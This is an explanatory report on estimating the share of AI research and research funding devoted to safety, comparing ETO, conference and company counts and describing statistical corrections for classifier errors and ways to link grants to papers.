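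The auditor should publish a plan before seeing the results. The plan should specify the awards, the cleaning rules, the exact version of the model, its settings, the full prompt, and how the auditor will treat awards labeled UNCLEAR. It should also set a minimum score on the hidden test, so that the auditor can't decide afterward that a poor score is good enough. If the model scores below the minimum, the auditor can revise the prompt, but then needs a fresh test set and should publish both attempts.

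Choosing one model and prompt in advance prevents an auditor from picking the most convenient result, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice. The auditor can name two or three alternative models and prompts in the same plan, run them all, and publish every estimate. If the estimates range from 2% to 6%, readers will know that a reported rise from 3% to 4% means little.

Companies update and withdraw the models they host, so an unchanged prompt may give different answers a year later or stop working. A model with downloadable weights avoids this, because others can keep a copy and repeat the audit. If the auditor prefers a stronger hosted model, they can save its label, quotation and explanation for every award so that others can at least check the original results.

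## How small is safety's share of AI research?

The most widely quoted estimate, that 2% of AI research concerns safety, comes from ETO, which draws on a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. For 2017 to 2022, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 English-language articles on AI safety, and ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million on AI in general. Those rounded totals give 2.5%, so the exact share was probably slightly lower and rounded down to 2%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023 and again put the share at about 2%.

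Safety's share of AI articles nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, which a six-year average doesn't show. Safety articles grew 315% over that period, while AI articles grew 121%.

The 2% also covers much more than catastrophic risk. ETO defines safety broadly, and the prominent groups of safety articles it found were about data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), fairness, explanation, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike a model's training data.

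### How ETO's software finds safety articles

ETO's staff could not read 1.2 million articles, so they trained software to do it. According to ETO's documentation, they started with the 2,806 articles they had labeled by hand and 15,000 unlabeled articles on AI. They set aside 15% of these for writing 83 labeling rules, each of which can count toward deciding whether an article concerns safety. Sixty-nine of the rules look for particular words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. The other 14 use the group of similarly worded articles that the article belongs to.

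Articles got about five votes on average, and the votes conflicted for roughly one article in ten. Software combined each article's votes into a provisional label. A logistic regression, a statistical model that turns features of a text into a probability, then learned from these labels. Most of the rules work like keyword searches, so the finished classifier may share some of their trouble with ambiguous words.

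On hand-labeled test articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If those figures held for the whole AI literature, ETO's count would be about 9% too high, because the classifier would wrongly flag more articles than it missed.

The figures can't hold for the whole literature, though. ETO reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and an average F1 of 82.5% across safety and other articles. All these scores fit together only if about 31% of the test articles concerned safety. The classifier must then have wrongly flagged about 13% of the other test articles. At that error rate, it would have flagged at least 13% of all AI articles, but it flagged only 2%. Ordinary AI articles must therefore be much easier to reject than the test articles, many of which came from safety-related conferences. ETO doesn't report how often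 the classifier errs on ordinary articles.

### The current share, worldwide and in the United States

ETO's public dashboard, the Research Almanac, now covers 2019 to 2024. It does not give an overall figure for safety's share of AI research, but one can be calculated from its country tables. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with US-based authors, or 21% of the world total, so there are about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. It lists 459,932 AI articles with authors based in China, or 25% of the world total, so there are about 1.84 million AI articles worldwide. Safety's share is therefore about 3%.

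Even a low error rate could change that figure substantially. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of the safety articles. If it never flags an irrelevant article, the true share is about 3.8%. If it wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant articles, the true share is 2.5%, and if it wrongly flags 2%, the share is 1.3%. Across all fields, 51% of the articles in ETO's database have no abstract, so the classifier must sometimes classify an article from its title alone.

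Some people cite 5% for the United States instead of 2%. Semafor reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% for China. This is consistent with the 2%, which also comes from ETO's data. In ETO's first count, 40% of safety articles had American authors, but only 18% of AI articles did. The American share of safety articles was therefore 2.2 times the American share of AI articles, and 2.2 times safety's worldwide share of 2.4% is a little over 5%. Chinese authors had 12% of safety articles and 25% of AI articles, so safety's share of Chinese AI research was about half the world average.

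In the current tables, safety's share of AI research is 4.5% for the United States and 1.5% for China. The drop in the US figure isn't good evidence of a real decline. The proportion of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% in ETO's first count to 30% in the second and 21% in the current data, even though the three periods overlap heavily. The US total also fell slightly, from about 12,000 articles to 11,829, although the current period drops 2017 and 2018 and adds two years of much higher output. In 2025 ETO changed its data sources and how it matches authors to organizations, which probably explains much of the drop. An auditor should compare countries within one edition of the data and avoid comparing editions.

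Semafor also pointed out that CSET, the center that runs ETO, has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety and could use a low estimate to argue for more spending. But ETO's broad definition raises the estimate, so there is no obvious sign that the funding influenced it.

### Counts at leading conferences

Two newer counts used language models to classify papers at leading conferences, and both found that safety's share had risen well above 2%. The conference tracker covers three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its model classified 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers (4.2%) as safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro covered those three conferences and seven others, including some on language technology and some on AI ethics, and found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 (3.1%).

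| Year | Conference tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% (9 papers) | Not covered |
| 2020 | 0.7% (26) | 0.5% (34) |
| 2023 | 1.5% (101) | 1.5% (160) |
| 2024 | 4.2% (370) | 4.0% (580) |
| 2025 | 6.1% (744) | 6.4% (1,282) |
| 2026 | 8.3% (999) | Not covered |

The tracker came out before NeurIPS 2026 took place, so its 2026 figure leaves out that conference. Safety's share has been similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS may not change the figure much.

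Silva and Oduro classified papers in two stages. An inexpensive model first sorted all 69,290 into four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when unsure, and put 3,172 in the safety class. A related model then read those candidates and rejected the ones in which safety was only a side note. Its prompt was about 4,100 words long and included worked examples of borderline cases. Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the first stage cut the cost by about 81%.

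To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, label samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. On whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's real concerns, kappa was only 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that falls less when one answer dominates, was 0.79. One of the two researchers then reviewed the disagreements. Of the 30 at the first stage, the reviewer sided with the original model on 12 and thought it should have dropped the paper in the other 18. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so precision and recall for the safety class can't be estimated from this study.

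The rise in percentage points is more certain than the growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that the share of first-stage candidates was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share every year. Candidates would therefore have risen about fourfold, from roughly 2% of papers to 8%, whereas confirmed papers rose 13-fold, even though both shares rose by about six percentage points. The tracker's 25-fold increase is also sensitive to small changes in the starting count, which was nine papers.

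The two counts match closely from 2023 to 2025, but they aren't independent. Both had DeepSeek models classify papers from titles and abstracts alone, each using a four-way scheme with a class for frontier safety. All 17 of the tracker's safety topics appear on Silva and Oduro's list, and the tracker's three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers. The match is good evidence that the approach is repeatable, but a panel of experts could still draw the boundary of safety research elsewhere.

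### Why 2% and 8% can both be right

Most of the gap between ETO's estimates and the tracker's latest figure comes from the years they cover. ETO's current data end in 2024. If we pool the tracker's results for 2019 to 2024, safety's share is 1.9%, compared with 3% in ETO's data for the same period. We would expect the tracker's share to be lower because its definition is narrower.

AI research published outside leading conferences also differs from the papers presented at them. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counted nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, more than three times the number on safety. Such applied work makes the denominator larger, but no single application has much effect. Removing all the medical articles while keeping the safety count the same would raise safety's share only from 3.0% to 3.4%.

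Studies can also reach similar totals while counting very different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, searched them for 216 safety and ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. They classed 2,874 papers (2.8%) as purely about safety. That is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, but partly by coincidence. Most of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety fell outside Silva and Oduro's narrower class, so someone choosing papers to fund or cite would get very different results from the two lists.

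### How many papers concern catastrophic risk directly

Both conference counts found very few papers on the topics most directly connected with catastrophe.

| Main topic | Conference tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 28 |
| Share of safety papers | 4.3% | 1.3% |
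| Share of all papers | 0.18% | 0.04% |

Silva and Oduro found that about one paper in 2,500 was mainly about one of these topics, while the tracker's count was about one in 550.

Silva and Oduro found fewer of these papers even though they covered all three of the tracker's conferences and others besides, so the choice of conferences can't explain the shortfall. For 2022 to 2024, the two projects' totals for those three conferences differ by only one paper. The additional conferences do lower their percentages by enlarging the denominator.

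The difference in years covered probably explains much of the gap. The tracker includes 2026, and 43% of its safety papers are from that year. If the four topics had made up the same fraction of safety papers every year, about 58 of the 101 papers would date from before 2026. The real number is probably lower, since the tracker's creators say that work on dangerous capabilities and scheming grew from almost nothing.

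Differences in categories probably explain some of the rest. Silva and Oduro had two topics that the tracker lacked: harm and trustworthiness evaluations (91 papers) and auditing (13 papers). A paper testing whether a model gives dangerous advice could go under harm evaluations in their scheme, but the nearest topic in the tracker might be dangerous-capability tests. Dangerous-capability tests alone account for 44 of the 73 papers separating the two totals. Silva and Oduro also excluded papers in which safety was a side note, but the tracker counted them.

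The figure of 28 could easily be wrong by a large factor. Silva and Oduro put all four topics in one larger group of 259 papers. They measured the two models' agreement only on the larger groups, where it was 85%, so that check can't show whether a paper belongs under dangerous-capability tests or harm evaluations. If 28 of the other 231 papers in the group were really about one of the four topics, the count would double.

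Both projects probably also miss relevant work at the conferences they cover. Silva and Oduro excluded the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and the tracker's nearly identical totals suggest that it did too. Researchers who build a test for dangerous capabilities may well submit it to one of those tracks. Neither project covers workshops, where researchers often present early work.

### What AI companies publish

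AI companies do a lot of safety research that never reaches a conference. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It defined safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale accident or misuse risks, which is closer to catastrophic risk than most definitions of AI safety.

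Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers on the companies' websites and a preprint server. Of these, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. None was mainly about control. The study didn't count other papers by the companies, so it doesn't show what share of the companies' research is about safety. An earlier version of the study left out some relevant papers because of an error in the code.

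Three companies produced nine papers on dangerous capabilities in two and a half years, while Silva and Oduro found 11 at ten conferences over six years. Some papers may be in both counts, and the categories differ, but the comparison suggests that conference data miss much of this work.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The model classified 1,178 of them (12.5%) as safety and reliability research. This category is much broader than catastrophic risk because it includes bias, privacy and problems with products already in use.

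Strauss and colleagues also divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for instance, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

One of their tables lists 383 safety papers from companies and 2,157 papers under "all" generative AI. The "all" row must exclude the safety papers, because the numbers for companies and universities add up to 9,439 only if the safety papers are added to it. The unadjusted share for companies is therefore 383 out of 2,540, or 15%. Someone checking these results could mistakenly get 18% by dividing 383 by 2,157.

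The 12.5% figure is much higher than ETO's 2% or 3% partly because it is a share of a different body of research. Strauss and colleagues included only generative AI and chose institutions known for leading research. They found university papers by searching for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", which would miss most work on robots, medical images and older kinds of machine learning. They also counted every research post on the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI as generative AI research.

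A smaller analysis, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tracked how safety's share of publications has changed at individual companies. It used a language model to classify 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall may be due to missing data, because a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke hadn't searched. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share even if its safety team is large.

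Counts of responsible-AI papers are broader than any of these. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks academic publications on responsible AI, using a framework with 14 dimensions. Safety is one, alongside others such as data stewardship and environmental sustainability. An auditor could compare a count of responsible-AI papers with a portfolio's trustworthy-AI share, but not with its catastrophic-risk share.

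### The estimates side by side

| Count | What counted | Denominator | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first estimate | Broad AI safety, including bias and explanation | About 1.2 million English-language AI articles | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| ETO, second estimate | Same | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| ETO, current data | Same | About 1.84 million English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | About 3%, calculated from country figures |
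| Conference tracker | Frontier safety | 55,794 papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall; 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | Frontier safety, as at least a co-equal goal | 69,290 papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall; 6.4% in 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro, four topics | Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | Same 69,290 papers | 2020–2025 | 0.04% |
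| Roytburg and Miller | Broad AI safety, excluding papers that mix it with ethics | 102,329 papers at twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2.8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, including products in use | 9,439 generative AI papers from 11 institutions | January 2020–March 2025 | 12.5% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse | None | January 2022–July 2024 | 80 papers |

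Frontier safety had reached about 8% of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026. Papers mainly about the four most severe topics were well under 1% of the total in both conference counts, although interpretability and other general work may also reduce catastrophic risk. The claim that "safety is 2% of AI research" is now out of date for leading conferences, and the 2% figure was never an estimate of work on catastrophic risk.

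### Why a share of papers is not a share of money or effort

Safety's share of papers can differ from its share of spending because papers differ greatly in cost. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on AI research, including $1 million (10%) on safety. If safety papers cost $50,000 each and other papers cost $100,000, the funder gets 20 safety papers and 90 others, so safety's share of papers is 18%. If safety papers cost $200,000 each, perhaps because they require experiments on very large models, the share is only 5%.

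Paper counts also don't measure effort. A short theoretical paper by two people counts as much as one that took thirty people a year. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions, which shows who contributed but not how much work the paper took.

Companies' choices about what to publish can also distort safety's apparent share of their research. One reader of Finke's analysis said that leading AI companies rarely share research that would improve their most capable models. If a company with 10 safety projects and 90 others published 8 of the safety projects and 20 of the others, safety would be 29% of its publications but 10% of its projects. Secrecy can also make safety's share look smaller than it is. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold safety research that would help competitors or show attackers how to get around a model's defenses. Outsiders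 can't tell which effect is larger without seeing unpublished work.

The tracker also leaves out papers rejected by its three conferences, which accepted only 20% to 30% of submissions. Its creators say that a large part of safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. If safety researchers use these outlets more than other AI researchers do, conference counts understate safety's share of AI research.

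Publication counts also combine work funded by many sources in different years. A paper published in 2026 may come from a grant awarded in 2022, a company's own budget, or several sources at once. The rise in safety papers therefore doesn't show that any particular agency has changed its priorities.

The Federation of American Scientists' study of NSF estimated that trustworthy AI usually received 10% to 15% of the computing directorate's AI money, while ETO's data put safety at about 5% of American AI papers over a similar period. These estimates could both be right, since their definitions differ, notably on privacy research, and ETO also counted papers from companies and from researchers with other funders. But a guess at the directorate's spending on trustworthy AI based on the 5% figure would have been too low by a factor of two or three.

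## How can imperfect labels be turned into a funding share?

An auditor who knows how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake can correct its total without knowing which awards it got wrong. The correction matters most for rare categories such as catastrophic risk, where even a fairly accurate classifier can produce an estimate twice the true share.

### Why classifiers overcount rare categories

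Suppose 50 of 1,000 awards are relevant, and a classifier finds 90% of the relevant awards (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the irrelevant ones (its false-positive rate). On average, it flags 45 relevant awards and 47.5 irrelevant ones, so fewer than half of the flagged awards are relevant. The classifier therefore flags 9.25% of all awards, nearly double the true share of 5%.

The same classifier would do much better on a common category:

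| True share | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 49% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% |
| 33% | 33% | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

The two kinds of mistake cancel out when a third of awards are relevant. Above that, the classifier undercounts slightly.

Missed awards can lower this classifier's count by a tenth at most, but wrong flags can multiply it, because they come from the much larger group of irrelevant awards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where the team estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. The team therefore writes prompts to keep false positives as low as possible while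 maintaining acceptable recall. An auditor who only wants a total should probably do the same, but one who plans to read every flagged award should put recall first.

The overcount can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model labeled 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs as showing signs of substance misuse. Adjusting for errors found in a review reduced the estimate to 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

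### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a solution in 1978. Let *p* be the true share, *q* the flagged share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The flagged share consists of the relevant awards that the classifier finds and the irrelevant ones that it wrongly flags:

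q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives q = f + (r − f) × p, and solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

For the classifier above, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the true 5%.

The correction removes the bias but can leave the estimate very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

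For the same reason, an auditor needs to check many irrelevant awards. If the classifier wrongly flags 5 of 100 irrelevant awards, its false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With a flagged share of 9.25% and a recall of 90%, the formula could then give a corrected share anywhere from a negative number to 8%. If the classifier wrongly flags 50 of 1,000, the corrected share is between about 3.3% and 6.3%.

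The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. If the true share is 5%, and readers find 90% of the relevant awards but wrongly mark 2% of the others as relevant, they would report a share of 6.4%. Correcting the classifier to match their labels would reproduce that 6.4%.

### Correcting ETO's 2%

A simpler version of the formula uses precision. The flagged share times precision is the share of all items that the classifier flags correctly. The true share times recall is the same quantity, so:

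true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

ETO's classifier flagged about 2% of AI articles as safety research. At the 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall measured on its validation set, the true share is 2% × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or 1.8%. If precision across all AI articles were 40%, the true share would be 1.0%. The 40% is an illustration, but ETO warns that its model sometimes produces false positives.

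Precision could well be lower in the full collection, because safety articles made up about 31% of the validation set. That share follows from ETO's F1 scores of 76.3% for safety articles and 82.5% on average, which imply 88.7% for other articles. An F1 score is twice the number of correct labels in a class, divided by that number plus all the mistakes of both kinds. Only one mix of articles fits all the scores. Per 1,000 validation articles, it is approximately:

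| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| Other articles | 91 | 600 | 691 |

For the other articles, F1 is 1,200 / (1,200 + 91 + 62), or 88.7%, as required.

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.02 − 0.13) / (0.80 − 0.13), or about −16%, with the validation set's false-positive rate of 13% (91 of 691). Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this can arise when the validation data don't carry over to the main study. On ordinary articles, a false-positive rate of about 0.5% would give the 73% precision, but a rate of just 1.2% would give 40%.

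Recall might not carry over either. If safety articles in ordinary journals are harder to recognize and the classifier finds only half of them, the true share would be 2.9% at 73% precision. ETO could measure the precision to within about six percentage points by reading a random sample of 300 flagged articles, but checking recall would take much more reading.

Borrowed error rates are especially risky for comparisons. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, the graders' error rates differed greatly between the two models they graded. Applying one set of error rates to both models made the better one look worse than the other, with high apparent confidence.

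The same thing could happen to a funding trend. In the earlier example, promises of "safe AI" raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 6% while the true share stayed at 3%. Correcting both years with the first year's rate would still show the share rising from 3% to 7%.

### Reading flagged and unflagged awards

The auditor can avoid borrowing error rates by reading random samples of the flagged and unflagged awards in the portfolio itself. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains how to combine the results. For each group, the auditor multiplies the total number of awards by the relevant fraction of the sample, then adds the two estimates. Here is an example with the same classifier and 10,000 awards:

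| Group | Awards | Awards read | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 925 | 300 | 146 | 450 |
| Unflagged | 9,075 | 600 | 3 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 900 | 149 | 495 |

The estimated share is 495 out of 10,000, or about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.4% to 5.9%. Dividing 149 by 900 would wrongly give 17%, because the auditor read a much larger fraction of the flagged awards than of the others. Reading 900 awards chosen at random from the whole portfolio would also give an estimate of about 5%, but the interval would be nearly twice as wide, from about 3.8% to 6.6%.

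Dividing the awards into more groups, for instance by the classifier's confidence, can further reduce the number the auditor has to read. In simulations on online comments, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that the best way of grouping and sampling cut labeling effort by up to half. The worst did no better than random sampling, so the auditor should run a small pilot first.

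As with a keyword search, finding no relevant awards among 300 unflagged ones means, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of all unflagged awards are relevant. If a fraction *u* were relevant, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *u*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *u* is about 1%. In this portfolio, 1% of the unflagged awards is about 90 awards. With 450 relevant awards among the flagged ones, recall could be as low as 83%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 unflagged awards without finding a relevant one, which would take 600 hours at 12 minutes each.

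It is therefore a mistake to report 100% recall after finding no relevant documents in a small sample of the rejected ones. Webber gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it rejects, for a true recall of 25%. A reviewer who reads 100 of the rejected documents has about a 5% chance of finding no relevant ones and concluding that the search missed nothing. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small.

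Awards that people have already read and rejected need checking too. Lawyers who use software to find documents for a lawsuit often sample only the documents that nobody read, according to *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic legal documents. This misses relevant documents that a reviewer wrongly rejected. ACEDS cites a comparison in which sampling only unread documents gave a recall estimate of 94%, while sampling every group gave 65%. An auditor who has people read the awards a classifier chooses should draw a third sample from the awards those people reject.

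When a category is extremely rare, even a good correction can fail if the auditor applies it to the whole collection. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) measures harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, where about one person or report in a thousand qualifies. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to a group of reports already identified as hits, where relevant cases are far more common. This gives a stable count for that group, but an auditor using the same method would still have to estimate how many relevant awards were outside the group.

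### Prediction-powered inference

Another method combines the classifier's labels for every award with human labels for a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the classifier's total and subtract its average error on the items that people have labeled. If a relevant award has the label 1 and an irrelevant one has the label 0, the formula is:

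estimated share = classifier's share in the whole portfolio − average of (classifier's label − human label) in the sample

Each wrong flag adds 1 to the sum of the errors, and each missed award subtracts 1. Suppose people read 1,000 of the 10,000 awards, chosen at random, and find 47 wrong flags and 5 misses. The average error is (47 − 5) / 1,000, or 4.2%, so the estimated share is 9.25% − 4.2% = 5.05%.

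The auditor doesn't need to know the recall or the false-positive rate, and a poor classifier won't bias the result, though it may not reduce the margin of error. In this example, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, the same as if the auditor had used only the 1,000 human labels. The classifier makes about as many mistakes as there are relevant awards, so its labels add little information. With a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 5%, the margin would fall to about 0.8 points. Without a classifier, the auditor would have to read more than 3,000 awards to reach that margin. A refinement, PPI++, gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative, and in Fiedler's simulations it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction as the quality of the labels fell.

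*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for a valid result. In the basic version, the hand-read awards must be a random sample of the portfolio, so the auditor can't reuse awards that were easy to label. The auditor also can't use the same awards to develop the classifier and to correct it. When Song and colleagues used the same house-price data for both steps, the confidence intervals were too narrow.

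### From awards to dollars

These methods estimate a share of awards, which the auditor can't multiply by the budget to get dollars because awards differ in size. GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come* reported that NSF funded about 500 new AI projects in fiscal 2023 with more than $800 million, which works out to roughly $1.6 million per project. But some awards are much larger. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* reported that NSF and its partners had invested close to half a billion dollars in the AI institutes.

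Some posts get far more views than others, so Dobi and colleagues make popular posts more likely to enter the sample. An auditor can likewise make each award's chance of selection proportional to its size. A $2 million award would then be twice as likely as a $1 million award to be selected on each draw, and the fraction of draws that land on relevant awards would estimate the relevant share of the money. If 20 of 400 draws are relevant, the estimate is 5% of the dollars.

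The error rates also need to be weighted by award size. Abstracts for large institutes often cover several topics, so a classifier may mislabel them more often than it mislabels abstracts for small projects. An error rate that counts every award equally would then understate the share of funding that is mislabeled.

Even with perfect labels, the auditor needs a rule for awards with several aims. NIH counts a project's entire cost in every category it belongs to. For example, a project on depression in older men with diabetes would count in full under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. NIH says it has no accurate and uniform way to divide the costs, and it warns that the category totals don't add up to its budget. The UK health funders divide each award equally among its categories, and the Federation of American Scientists reported shares based on each award's main aim.

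The three rules give very different results for this invented $100 million AI portfolio. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns show how much counts as catastrophic-risk research.

| Invented award | Amount | Aims | Full counting | Equal splitting | Main aim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI institute for power grids | 20 | Forecasting demand (main), saving energy, control of AI agents, training students | 20 | 5 | 0 |
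| Smaller language models | 3 | Efficiency (main), dangerous-capability tests | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| AI help with making pathogens | 2 | Dangerous-capability tests (main), course materials | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Deception by language models | 1 | Detecting deception | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All other AI awards | 74 | None relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 26 | 8.5 | 3 |

The relevant share is 26% under full counting, 8.5% under equal splitting and 3% under the main-aim rule, even though the auditor has labeled every award correctly. The institute causes most of the difference. Without it, the shares would be 7.5%, 4.4% and 3.8% of the remaining $80 million. If the institute actually spends $1 million on controlling AI agents, full counting overstates that work by $19 million and equal splitting by $4 million, while the main-aim rule leaves out the $1 million.

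The choice of rule can also change which categories look like priorities. In *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*, Rentel, Simpson and Davé (2021) counted a UK medical research program's projects by health category. When they switched from full counting to equal splitting, metabolic and endocrine disease fell from fifth place to twelfth because its projects often belonged to other categories too. Mental health, whose projects rarely did, rose from ninth to fifth. Catastrophic risk research could also fall in rank under equal splitting if it is often one of several aims in a project.

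Auditors should also check how a funder calculated the total they divide by. NSF lists $635.65 million in AI funding for fiscal 2024 and notes that this amount may overlap with other topics and programs. Dividing AI safety funding by that figure gives its share of AI funding, but adding the figure to NSF's totals for other topics could count some money twice.

Equal splitting is a reasonable default for small awards, where a mistake has little effect on the total. For the few largest, the auditor can request the proposals and use any budget details they contain, or ask the investigators how much they spend on each aim.

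## What does following a grant's outputs add?

An award abstract describes a plan, so classifying abstracts measures only what researchers intended to do. To find out what the money produced, the auditor collects the papers that credit each award, classifies them with the same codebook, and compares the results with the award's label. This can reveal relevant work from awards whose abstracts never mentioned it, or projects that were proposed as safety research but produced something else. It is a poor way to estimate a funder's total spending on a category, because the records linking awards to papers are incomplete and papers don't list what they cost to produce.

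### From an award to its papers

Dimensions matches papers' funding acknowledgements, which ideally include award numbers, to its grant records. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Dimensions to link about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards to their papers. When a paper existed as both a preprint and a published article, they counted only the published version.

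Funders also keep their own lists of grant outputs. Anyone can search NSF's repository of papers by award number, although some full texts are paywalled at first. NIH's grant database, RePORTER, relies on publications that researchers report in their award applications, according to *Mapping the Intersection of Research and Policy* (2025). Researchers' final project reports can add outputs that the databases lack, and sometimes explain a change of plan.

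A looser method is to match papers to awards by the investigator's name. Gao and colleagues linked the NSF education awards they studied to 84,519 papers by the awards' principal investigators, whether or not the award had paid for the paper. That suited their study of how researchers' careers went after funding, but applying it to an AI safety award would mean crediting the award with everything its investigator wrote.

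A person or a language model can classify a grant's papers by their titles and abstracts. Error rates measured on award abstracts may not hold for papers, so the auditor needs a separate set of hand-labeled papers. Shuffling award and paper abstracts together before people label them also helps, because the labelers then don't know which paper came from which award.

### Missing and misleading links

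*Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) compared the funders listed in three databases with the acknowledgements in the papers.

| Database | Funders in the papers that the database found | Funders in the database that were correct | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 54% |
| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 42% |
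| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 48% |

The Web of Science figures come from 250 papers and were calculated after the researchers had standardized the funders' names. The other figures come from 100 papers each. The OpenAlex and Dimensions samples included only papers for which the database listed at least one funder, so recall across all papers is probably lower. The test covered only the names of funding organizations. Finding the exact award is harder because authors sometimes leave out the award number.

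Missing links between awards and papers can make a productive award look like a failure. If a database finds 60% of these links, an award that led to one paper has a 40% chance of appearing unproductive. With two papers the chance is 16%, assuming the database misses them independently. *Enabling Discoveries*, a review of an NSF program for astronomical instruments, estimated that its automated search of acknowledgements found only about half of the relevant papers.

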